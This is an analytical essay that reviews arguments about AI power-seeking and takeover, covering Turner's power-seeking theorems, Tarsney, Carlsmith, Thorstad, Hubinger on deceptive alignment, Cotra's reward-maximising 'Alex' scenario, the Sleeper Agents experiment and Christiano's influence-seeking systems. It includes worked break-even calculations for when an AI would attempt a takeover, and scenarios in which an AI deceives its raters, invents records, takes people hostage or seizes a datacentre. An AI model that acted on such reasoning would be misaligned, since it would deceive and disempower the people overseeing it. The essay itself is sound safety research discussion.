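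Drexler starts from Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People often cite this to warn that a very intelligent AI could have a terrible goal, but it also implies that one could have a goal as narrow as translating one sentence. Google's translation system had no goal beyond that, and more intelligence would not have widened it. Such a system would waste resources by protecting itself or collecting computers. Drexler thinks developers can use ordinary pressure for efficiency to remove these actions, and even the planning behind them.

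An AI translator also shows that an AI can have a narrow goal and broad knowledge. It may need to understand chemistry, sport and human motives to translate well, but it still only turns one string of text into another.

Larger undertakings would consist of many services, with separate tasks for developing and providing each service, consulting users, allocating resources, checking quality and making upgrades. Drexler expects the collection to tend to preserve itself and gain resources, much as an economy does, because each service has local incentives to keep running and to bring in the resources it needs. He argues that this doesn't give the collection a will of its own. That seems right, but a system without a will can still do damage, as when competing fishing fleets empty a sea without any of them wanting to.

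Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his conceptual model fitted reality quite well, even though he had not anticipated anything like language models. A chatbot that answers one question at a time looks like a service, but less so if its operator gives it a bank account and asks it to build a business.

### What a narrow goal costs

Many valuable jobs require more than producing text. A company succeeds if people buy its products, and a laboratory succeeds if its drug cures patients. An AI that runs either one needs a model of the world and a standard of success that refers to the world, as Gillen and Barnett assume in their argument about ambitious tasks. *The Shutdown Problem* notes the large gains from giving AIs an understanding of the wider world and tools such as web browsers and robot limbs. It therefore looks for motives that would keep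 such AIs useful and willing to shut down.

Drexler accepts that goals of this kind can be dangerous. He imagines a system with internet access and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to cause it.

Defenders of narrow goals can reply that an AI may reason about the whole world while being scored only on the work it hands in. For example, a laboratory's AI could design an experiment and be scored on the quality of the design. It would have to predict how cells will respond to a drug, but it would gain nothing if anyone ran the experiment, so it would have no reason to make sure that someone did.

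Drexler observes that optimising advice for its results favours manipulating the client, whereas optimising for results *given that the client takes the advice* need not. Suppose sound advice is worth 10 to a client who follows it, but only half of clients will, while flattering advice is worth 6 and 95% will follow it. An AI scored on actual results gives the flattering advice, because its expected value is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the sound advice. An AI scored on what the advice would be worth if followed gives the sound advice, because 10 is more than 6.

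This leaves open what the AI learns to want from its scores. If it wants the design to be good, it can stop once it is, but if it wants the reviewer to award a high mark, it wants something to happen in the world and could deceive or threaten the reviewer to get it. Human review is also a weak safeguard if the design is too complicated for anyone to understand and the laboratory runs the experiment anyway.

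The loss of usefulness therefore depends on the job. For design, translation and advice, a deliverable may be most of what people want. When an AI helps run a company, someone has to act on each of its proposals, and a competitor whose AI acts directly may be faster. Byrnes accepts a similar loss in his own proposal, since an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about humans staying in control.

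### The whole world for an hour, or one garden for a century

Drexler's services are bounded in both scope and duration, but the two limits are independent. A goal can concern the whole world for a short time or a small part of it for a long time.

| Goal | Outcome space | Goal horizon | How power would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep birds off the seedlings in one garden this morning | One garden | A few hours | Hardly at all |
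| Keep one garden in flower for a century | One garden | 100 years | Staying switched on, owning the land, securing water |
| Keep as many of the world's lights as possible off for the next hour | The whole world | One hour | Controlling power grids, if there is time |
| Keep as many of the world's lights as possible off for a century | The whole world | 100 years | Controlling power grids and anyone who might repair them |

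The AI that cares about the world's lights for an hour probably has too little time to take over anything, but it could do enormous harm in that hour if it already had access to the power grids. The AI that looks after one garden for a century has plenty of time, and it could have reasons to influence events far beyond the garden, because a drought, a war or a new road could ruin its work.

Whether the AI would attempt a takeover depends on how well it expects the garden to do otherwise. Suppose a successful takeover would guarantee a century of flowers and a failed one would mean the end of the garden. The AI would then do better by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success were higher than the chance that ordinary gardening would produce a century of flowers. That chance might be 95% in a good climate, but only 10% if the local climate is getting drier.

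## The view that the ease of gaining power matters more than the form of the goal

Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep one room at 20°C until Sunday. The goal is bounded, short-term and narrow. The AI expects to succeed 99% of the time, because a power cut or an open window will occasionally let the room cool. If it could take control of the power grid, and of everyone who might open the window, in one second and with no downside, it would have a reason to do so, because the room would then stay at 20°C slightly more of the time.

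The same reasoning applies to almost any goal about the world if an AI can gain power with little effort and near-certain success. The break-even condition then reduces to whether the AI values a successful takeover more than its best harmless option. An AI that wants one paperclip meets this condition, as does one that wants as many as possible. A goal that lasts for a single session also meets it, provided the AI can gain power and use it within the session. Carlsmith writes in his 2025 essay that an AI that can take over this easily only has to see *some* instrumental value in having done so.

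If AIs can gain power that easily, giving them modest goals will achieve little, and developers should concentrate on making power hard to gain. Carlsmith calls this *option control* (shaping what an AI can do), as opposed to *motivation control* (shaping what it wants).

Some goals give an AI no reason to seek power, even when it could gain power without effort. Power can't improve a position on a chessboard, and an AI has no use for power in following a rule against telling lies. Researchers have tried to establish mathematically how common such goals are.

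### Counting the goals that favour more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most goals favour keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player has two choices:

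- If he goes left, a ghost kills him.
- If he goes right, he survives and can then choose between a cherry and an apple.

A goal might value the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. A player with this goal goes left. These values, like any three different values, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six orders, each giving a different goal.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
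|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six versions favour survival because the highest value is equally likely to land on any of the three outcomes, and two of them are on the right. If 99 outcomes were on the right and one stayed on the left, 99% of the versions would favour going right.

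The argument doesn't depend on the exact values assigned to the three outcomes. The count would be the same if they were 10, 5 and 0 or a million, 3 and 2. The argument also doesn't require an unbounded goal, because any goal over three outcomes has a highest value.

The full theorem covers environments in which an agent moves between states over many steps and receives a reward for each state it visits. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

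Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from state *s*, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot control where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

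A theorem by Turner and colleagues compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If every option the agent has after the second action has a counterpart among its options after the first, at least as many permuted reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is usually a state the agent can never leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

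### What impatience does to the result

The discount factor γ determines how much later options count. An agent with γ at 0 cares only about the next state, so, as Turner and colleagues point out, it has no general preference for the side with more options. When γ is close to 1, the agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up.

Suppose Pac-Man has to spend one step in a corridor before he reaches the fruit, and then stays with the fruit he chose. The four states have the rewards 10, 9, 7 and 0 in some order, which gives 24 versions. He prefers the corridor to the ghost when

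(1 − γ) × corridor + γ × better fruit > ghost.

The table shows how many versions favour the corridor, and how many do so if he can also stay there for ever.

| Discount factor | Has to leave the corridor | Can stay in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.99 | 16 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

When Pac-Man can stay in the corridor, the theorem applies at every discount factor, because staying there is the counterpart of staying with the ghost, so the count never falls below half. When he has to move on, nothing on the right is an exact counterpart of the ghost, and a moderately impatient player is more likely to prefer death. Turner and colleagues have a separate result for this kind of environment that favours the side with more final states, but it covers agents that maximise their average reward over time, which corresponds to a discount factor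 γ approaching 1.

A takeover is more like the corridor that Pac-Man has to leave, because the AI has to get through a period of effort or lost output before it can use its new options. The theorem therefore supports this view most when the AI is patient or the takeover is quick, which is consistent with the horizon condition.

### Decision rules other than maximising

Real AIs don't always find the best option, so Turner and Tadepalli asked which other decision rules produce the same tendency. They concluded that it is enough for a rule to be *retargetable*. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if any setting that leads to the ghost can be rearranged into one that leads to a fruit instead. The setting might be a utility function, or the reward that developers use in training.

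"Most" is defined here in terms of orbits. A setting's *orbit* is the set of all its rearrangements. The tendency has strength *n* if, in every orbit, at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. For the Pac-Man maximiser, the strength is 2. The next table shows the results of applying several rules to the six versions of the game. A version favours survival if the rule is more likely to choose a fruit than the ghost.

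| Rule | Favours survival | Neither | Favours death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the outcome with the lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfice: choose at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The satisficer never favours death, but it is indifferent in four of the six versions. On average across all six, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser, so settling for "good enough" doesn't remove the tendency.

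The random rule shows that the result assumes little and also means little. A player who picks an outcome by rolling a die "tends to seek power" in this sense because there are more ways to survive than to die, but we would not expect that player to fight off a ghost.

The rule that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, because rearranging the values never changes its choice. Similarly, if an AI refused to seize power whatever goal its prompt contained, changing that goal wouldn't make a takeover more likely.

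Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to training. A training process is retargetable if changing the reward changes what the resulting AI does, and developers want this because it lets them train AIs for many different tasks. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power. It is plausible that more powerful methods can train AIs to do a wider range of things, but this doesn't establish which rewards developers will choose.

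Turner has since criticized how people use the earlier theorem. In a warning added to his forum post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, he writes that the post presents an unrealistic picture, because reward functions are not goals and real-world policies are not optimal. Reward usually serves to adjust a network during training, and obtaining reward need not become the network's goal. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals a trained AI might have.

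### Bounded goals and absolute power

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves out rewards at each step and considers only final outcomes. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. One of these has the highest utility and another the lowest, so every utility function in this setting is bounded. Tarsney puts them all on a scale from 0 to 1.

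To represent ignorance about what an AI wants, he considers a *random agent*, which maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. Every way of distributing a given set of utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. The agent also expects its utilities to stay the same until it reaches an outcome. The results therefore assume that a goal lasts through one tree, but not that many copies share it.

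Tarsney then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose the agent can choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher by some measure, such as power:

- The measure is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one.
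- It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1.

In this framework, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that a second position does, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. But the agent may not care about the extra lotteries, so this kind of power is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

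Power meets a stricter condition, called absolute convergence, if the agent can take any lottery available from the weaker position and use the stronger one to shift its probabilities slightly in any direction. Money or computing power might meet this condition, because they can raise the chance of success for many different goals. An agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can then always do slightly better from the stronger position, so it would accept some small risk to get there. This is the most rigorous version of the argument that almost every agent would seek power that is very easy to gain.

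Real choices rarely have this form, because most options open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can be convergent, even in the weak sense, if its strict comparisons are to be strictly convergent as well. His proof uses two positions, which are easy to compare when there are four possible outcomes:

- *Veto.* The agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three happens with probability 1/3.
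- *Boost.* The agent picks one outcome to happen with probability 1/2, and each of the others happens with probability 1/6.

| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost | Value of full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost. We can't tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing how common each kind of agent is, so neither position is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour.

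Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever its goal. Absolute power is an idealisation, but small changes in what an agent can achieve make only small differences to its expected utility, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about AIs in a world like ours, where pursuing power is risky and even the most powerful people fall far short of absolute power.

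His result only partly supports the view that ease matters most. Suppose both agents already have the veto, and a failed attempt at full control would be worth 0. The hard-to-please agent would try if its chance of success were above 1/3. The easy-to-please agent already has everything it wants, so it would never accept any risk. The agents therefore behave differently when gaining power is risky, even though both goals are bounded and concern the same four outcomes.

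### What very easy takeover removes from the calculation

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out five factors that determine whether an AI has good reason to attempt a takeover. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies a similar analysis to an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. The table shows what each factor might be in her case, and what happens to it if an AI can take over very easily.

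| Factor | For the employee | If takeover is very easy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the harmless option | How much she likes her job and salary | Still matters |
| Ambition | What she could do with the money | Still matters, but a slight advantage over the harmless option is enough |
| Inhibition | How much she dislikes hacking and stealing | Matters less, since the AI may find a route that avoids what it dislikes |
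| Chance of success | Whether she would get away with it | Close to 1 |
| Aversion to failure | How much she fears prison | Hardly matters |

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies on the right-hand column. In his reconstruction, people build AIs that plan and care about outcomes in the world, and some of these AIs become able to take over very easily in many ways. Most of them would then value the result of a takeover at least slightly more than their best harmless option. They could also find a route that didn't violate their inhibitions, and they wouldn't have to worry about failing. The premise that takeover is easy supports each of the later steps. If it is false, we need to know how much a particular AI would gain from a takeover, what it would have to do and how much it could lose if it failed.

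In the later essay, Carlsmith separates two assumptions behind easy takeover, that the AI is very likely to succeed and that it has many routes to power. A high chance of success makes aversion to failure irrelevant, and a wide choice of routes lets the AI avoid those it is averse to taking. He expects the two to go together, but they might not. If an AI's only reliable route to power involved killing people, and it strongly disliked killing, it might not attempt a takeover even with a 99.9% chance of success.

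The usual worry about inhibitions is that an AI will find an alternative they don't quite cover, such as a way to mislead people that falls outside its own definition of lying. Carlsmith thinks this may be less of a problem in practice if developers have good control over what an AI is inhibited from doing. They could include rules against manipulation, hacking and doing anything people wouldn't approve of, and a rule against taking over by any route. But many people who worry about AI risk doubt that developers will have such control.

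One commenter under the first essay objected that even an easy takeover can be a bad deal. An AI could sell its labour and buy resources lawfully, whereas a violent takeover would use up or destroy some of what it was fighting for. If an AI could eventually get 98% of what it wants through trade, and a war it was certain to win would destroy 3%, it would be better off trading. A second commenter replied that the losses from war were already part of whether takeover is "very easy". The first answered that an option can be both possible and easy without being rational, since even small losses could exceed the gain from takeover.

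A third commenter expected AIs to place almost no value on harmless options, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't credibly promise them a share of the future. If so, an AI would gain very little from trade, and even a difficult takeover could be worth attempting. The main disagreement is therefore about how well an AI could do without taking over, which depends partly on its goal and partly on what people allow it to have.

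Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that if AI capabilities improved extremely fast, a single superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would make takeover very easy. But he also thinks people may well be able to avoid this. The first superintelligent AI would arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs had already changed, and some of those AIs might be improving security or monitoring the new one.

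He is less optimistic about avoiding a takeover by several AIs, because people would be relying on powerful AIs to keep one another in check, and the AIs might cooperate instead. If the AIs had different goals, a deal would usually leave less for each. Copies that want the same outcome wouldn't need to divide the gains, so the form of the goal matters again in this case.

### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

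The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first. Someone who likes money, for example, usually won't rob a badly guarded bank. A third claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, goes further still, because it requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity.

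An AI doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to avoid this. If it thought it slightly too important that people drink green tea, it would be misaligned, but hardly a threat. Thorstad suggests two much stronger kinds of misalignment that could support the argument:

- In *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI places much less disvalue on some forms of human disempowerment than it should.
- In *rapid swamping*, an AI values some other goal so much that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

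Let *D* be the disvalue that an AI places on disempowering humanity, and *G* the value it would gain for its other goals by doing so. If the attempt is certain to succeed and has no other downsides, the AI prefers to disempower humanity when *G* > *D*. Underweighting makes *D* too small, and swamping makes *G* very large.

Catastrophic underweighting requires none of the four properties, because it depends on what the AI cares about and how much, rather than on the form of its goal. Even the AI that heats one room until Sunday could underweight disempowerment, and with *D* at zero, a tiny *G* would be enough to favor takeover. A chess engine doesn't disvalue human disempowerment either, but it has nothing to gain from power, so its *G* is zero. Underweighting removes a reason against takeover, but the AI still needs an outcome in the world that power would help it bring about.

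Rapid swamping is closely related to unboundedness. If *D* is 1,000 and the AI's other goals can never be worth more than 100 in total, *G* can't exceed *D*. If each extra paperclip is worth 1, then 1,001 of them are enough for *G* to exceed *D*. But the goal doesn't have to be unbounded, since a ceiling of a million would also be high enough. A long horizon and a large outcome space make swamping easier because they leave more time and material for the gains to build up. For example, if an AI gained 1 unit a day, its gains would take almost three years to outweigh a *D* of 1,000.

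Neither kind of misalignment requires a goal that stays the same across contexts. The safeguard does have to persist, because if *D* is large in most conversations but close to zero in some, the AI will be dangerous in those, whatever its other goals are.

Thorstad's distinction also shows a weakness in the idea of free power. An AI gives up nothing by taking over only if it doesn't mind what the takeover does to people. An AI that placed a very high value on people staying in control would lose something it cared about, even if it could take over in a second. So the ease of gaining power depends partly on the content of the goal, although it may not depend on the goal's form.

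Thorstad doubts that AIs will be misaligned to this degree. The known examples of training gone wrong are mostly small, such as an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. Language models also understand what people want much better than such agents do. When he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is decent evidence that the model understood the problem, but weak evidence about what a far more capable AI would do. An AI can know what people want without caring about it, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match its actions.

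His objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues are stronger. The theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will also gather resources at the expense of others. Power as they define it, the ability to achieve a range of goals, isn't inherently a threat to anyone. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever any one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

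Thorstad also tests the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The agent does only harmless internal things there, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 98 states and the outside world has two. For a patient agent, the best state would be in Dreamland in 98% of the permuted versions. If the counting argument is sound, developers could make most AIs harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If an intelligent AI would instead regard the Dreamland states as much the same, the number of states isn't a good guide to what it will do.

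The second answer seems right, and it applies to shutdown too. The count depends on which differences between outcomes the agent cares about. Defenders of the theorem could reply that real goals are more likely to distinguish between states of the outside world than between ways of counting sheep. That is a reasonable assumption about what AIs' goals rank, but it doesn't come from the theorem.

Thorstad's last objection is that counting permutations of someone's values doesn't show how likely they were to end up with the values they have. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values have 24 permutations, and 18 of them favour a crime. It doesn't follow that the person was lucky to turn out decent, because their upbringing didn't pick an ordering at random. Carlsmith makes a similar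 point with an example he attributes to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a car from a factory not to work. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is an open empirical question whether developers can shape AIs' motivations as reliably as a factory assembles cars.

Other philosophers doubt that power is a convergent goal, at least in a worrying sense. According to Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering humanity could reduce those options, for example by leaving the AI fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful, and nothing interesting follows. Tarsney cites Nate Sharadin as another sceptic about instrumental convergence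 arguments in general.

Tarsney replies to Gallow that even his simplest results matter, because they imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an AI is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would be very bad for it. Calculating that probability would require well-supported assumptions about which utility functions AIs are likely to have, and nobody has them yet.

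## Which property each well-known argument needs

Five arguments have shaped much of the debate about AI takeover, and they assume different things about an AI's goal. We can test whether an argument needs a property by removing the property and checking whether every step still works. For example, suppose an argument has an AI waiting for a payoff that comes after training. If the AI's goal ends before then, the AI has nothing to wait for, and the argument fails.

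### Pretending to be aligned

A model is *deceptively aligned* if it behaves well in the short term purely as a means to a misaligned long-term goal. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has made the most detailed case for expecting this. As *Two Tales of AI Takeover* presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Early in training, a model learns rules of thumb and rough goals that help it score well.
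2. It comes to understand that it is in training and how training changes it.
3. Training turns the rough goals into consistent long-term ones, partly because these are supposedly simpler for a network to represent.
4. With almost any long-term goal, the model now does best by behaving as its developers want until they can no longer correct it. Many misaligned goals therefore lead to the same good behaviour as the one intended goal, so training will probably produce a misaligned one.
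5. Once people can no longer correct it, the model pursues its own goal openly, if necessary by taking over.

The first four steps still hold if the goal has a ceiling. A model whose goal is to have one particular diamond in a museum next century has as much reason to get through training unchanged as a model whose goal is to have as many diamonds as possible. The ceiling matters only in step 5, where it may make a takeover less attractive than some harmless option.

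If the goal ended with each episode, step 4 would fail, because the goal wouldn't depend on anything that happens after training. The goal also has to depend on something that the developers' decisions affect. If it concerned only the text of the current answer, the model would have no reason to protect itself from retraining.

Violet Hour objects that the number of possible misaligned goals matters only if we already expect the model to have a long-term goal. The objection borrows a parody from the researcher Quintin Pope, in which an image generator could draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for. There are countless llamas it could draw and only one straightforward way to draw just the requested picture, but nobody expects to find a llama. The comparison is a little unfair, because the llama does nothing for the final picture, whereas a long-term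 goal would give the model a motive to score well. But a model that simply aims to do its current task well already has that motive. So counting goals can't replace step 3, which has to explain why the model would have a long-term goal.

### Learning to maximise reward

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, with people scoring much of its work. She assumes that Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce one, and that Magma takes only basic precautions. If all of this holds, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not:

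1. Training makes Alex a capable planner that understands its own training, including the psychology of the people who score it.
2. Those people make predictable mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Training therefore favours working out what will score best and doing that, which Cotra calls playing the training game.
3. Magma deploys a huge number of copies of Alex, and they speed up research until people can no longer follow what they are doing.
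4. Eventually the copies can expect more reward from seizing control of the reward process than from continuing to please people.
5. They take over. If they want something other than reward, freedom from human control will probably help them get that too.

Step 4 doesn't require an unbounded goal. Magma can't give Alex the top reward every time, because Alex would then have nothing left to learn from training. So Alex could always gain some reward by controlling the process, even if the top reward is modest. If that gain is small, trying to take control is worthwhile only if the chance of success is high, but in Cotra's story the copies keep getting more powerful until it is.

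The goal does have to concern the world. Cotra considers several things that Alex might count as reward:

- If it is the number stored in Magma's datacentre, Alex could seize the building and edit the number.
- If it is the number that certain people enter, Alex could take them hostage.
- If it is those people's belief that Alex is doing well, Alex could show them invented records.

Power would help in each case because the reward depends on something outside the task. A model that ranked only its own answers, as a chess engine ranks positions, would have no use for the datacentre.

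### Do these two arguments need a constant, long-term goal?

*Two Tales* claims that both arguments need context-independent, beyond-episode goals. A commenter under the post considered each property separately for each argument and accepted only that deceptive alignment needs beyond-episode goals.

Violet Hour and the commenter are both right about that one. The commenter adds that an AI without such goals could still deceive in other ways, such as lying at the start of an episode to gain something at the end. But it would have no reason to behave well throughout training for the sake of what comes afterwards.

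Violet Hour is closer to the truth on whether deceptive alignment needs a constant goal, though the goal only has to keep coming back, as it does for the commenter's part-time paperclip maximiser, and doesn't have to be present in every episode. If that model still had its paperclip goal 5% of the time after deployment, 50,000 out of a million instances would have it, which might be plenty for a takeover. Cotra describes a similar motive in a footnote, where a model with the goal of discovering all the secrets of the universe would aim for a high reward because developers would then be more likely to make more models like it. This would help only if the later models had the same goal.

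A model can also behave well in training and badly afterwards without any constant goal. Violet Hour mentions Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when its input contained a simple marker of deployment. Such a model could be as harmful as a deceptively aligned one. But its good behaviour doesn't come from reasoning that behaving well now will help it later, so it doesn't fit Hubinger's argument.

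Whether a reward-maximising model needs a beyond-episode goal to be dangerous depends on what it counts as reward. In Cotra's scenario, the company Magma trains its model, Alex, to maximise total reward up to the end of the current episode. Violet Hour argues that a model that cares only about this total probably wouldn't attempt a takeover once deployed. A commenter replies that it could take over within the episode. This works if the episode is long enough, and Cotra imagines long episodes in which Alex might investigate an odd result, run experiments and write a paper. Such an episode could fit a takeover that takes a day, but probably not one that takes a year.

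Alex could also have a reason to take over after a short episode has ended. If it cares about the score that finally goes on record, it has to consider that Magma might discover some cheating months later and change the score. Suppose the top score is 1, honest work earns 0.8, and Magma changes the score to −10 if it catches Alex cheating or attempting a takeover. If Alex has worked honestly, a takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds

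(0.8 + 10)/(1 + 10) ≈ 98%.

Now suppose Alex cheated when detection seemed very unlikely, and Magma then hires auditors who have a 30% chance of finding out. Alex's expected score without a takeover falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, and the break-even chance of success falls to

(−2.3 + 10)/(1 + 10) = 70%.

A commenter under Cotra's post argues that short tasks are less of a safeguard if scores can be revised afterwards, because Alex, the AI in the post, then has more reason to seize the datacentre, even though the episode is over and its score has a ceiling. In the commenter's view, an AI might even help with a takeover because it expects the winning AIs to lower its score if it doesn't.

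A goal about the final record is a beyond-episode goal, because it concerns what happens to the record after the episode ends. Violet Hour is therefore right about this version of the argument, and the commenter is right about the version in which Alex collects reward during a long episode. Both versions require Alex to care about a period longer than the takeover, whether or not that period falls within the episode.

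The remaining claim is that reward maximisation needs a constant goal. The commenter thinks it makes little sense to imagine otherwise, because wanting reward is by definition a single goal that doesn't depend on context. But the goal could be constant only as a rule, like the taxi driver's, while the outcome it favours varies. Each instance of Alex might want a high score only for its own episode. One such instance could still try to seize the datacentre, so a single instance can attempt harm even if other instances want different outcomes.

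A joint takeover by many copies of an AI would be easier if they all wanted the same outcome. But copies that each want a high score in their own episode would find it unusually easy to make a deal, because after a takeover they could record the top score for every episode using almost no resources. A deal would be much harder between an AI that wants to turn the world's metal into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples.

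Violet Hour also doubts that a model would seek reward outside training, where reward has no clear meaning and the model would have to extend the concept to something like a number in a particular building. Violet Hour thinks the model might instead fall back on the kind of behaviour that used to earn reward. Similarly, people who lose their faith don't devote themselves to doing what God would have wanted if he existed. This objection is good if training has ended permanently, but weaker against Cotra's scenario, where Magma continues to score and train Alex after deployment.

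In a comment under her post, Cotra says she is agnostic about whether Alex values reward for its own sake. She claims that training selects for models that work out how to get the most reward, whatever motivates them. Violet Hour replies that a claim about behaviour in training isn't enough to predict a takeover. This seems right, because step 5 depends on what Alex wants once people lose control. Cotra does argue that most other motives would also lead Alex to seize power, but she still assumes that Alex has lasting motives that power would help it satisfy. Violet Hour wants someone to defend that assumption.

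A single argument can also combine the two stories. Ngo and colleagues warn that AIs could learn to deceive people for reward and could also learn misaligned goals that generalise beyond their training.

### Systems that seek influence

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, thinks an AI catastrophe probably won't consist of one malicious system taking its creators by surprise. The second half of his essay describes how control could pass to many systems instead:

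1. Training tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps the ones that score well.
2. Once policies understand the world well enough, some of them seek influence. They score well, because performing well is a good way to gain it.
3. Testing for good behaviour doesn't reliably remove these policies, since seeming helpful is also a good way to gain influence.
4. People come to depend on automated systems so heavily that they couldn't recover if many of them failed at once.
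5. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a series of failures. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating, and people permanently lose control.

Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking policies would be, but he finds it very plausible that they would arise by default, partly because a wide variety of goals could lead to seeking influence.

The systems don't need to share a goal. One might pursue profits for a company and another a larger budget for a police force, and both would seek influence. The argument holds even if a system's final goal changes, as long as the system keeps seeking influence.

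An unbounded desire for influence makes the argument stronger, because systems that keep expanding will outgrow those that stop. Suppose 1% of automated systems increase their influence by 10% a year while the influence of the rest stays the same. After 50 years, the expanding systems have about 117 times their original influence and hold about 54% of the total. But a ceiling of 200 times their original influence would make no difference over that period, so the desire doesn't have to be literally unbounded.

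The long time horizon is harder to remove from the argument. Competition can favour unplanned growth, as it does in bacteria, but a policy that performs well *in order to* gain influence, and stops cooperating when cooperation no longer helps it, must have goals that depend on what it can do with the influence later.

Christiano writes that his concern doesn't depend on a detailed story about how training works. Violet Hour doubts this, because influence-seeking systems might pursue influence only within limits they learned in training. For example, a sprinter may badly want a gold medal but refuse to poison the other runners, even if nobody would find out. Cotra considers a similar comparison with people and finds it unconvincing. She argues that people under the near-total control of a group that didn't share their values wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel, and that AIs would be in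 that position. Which comparison is better depends on how much an AI's own goals conflict with its work, and we can't learn that from either comparison.

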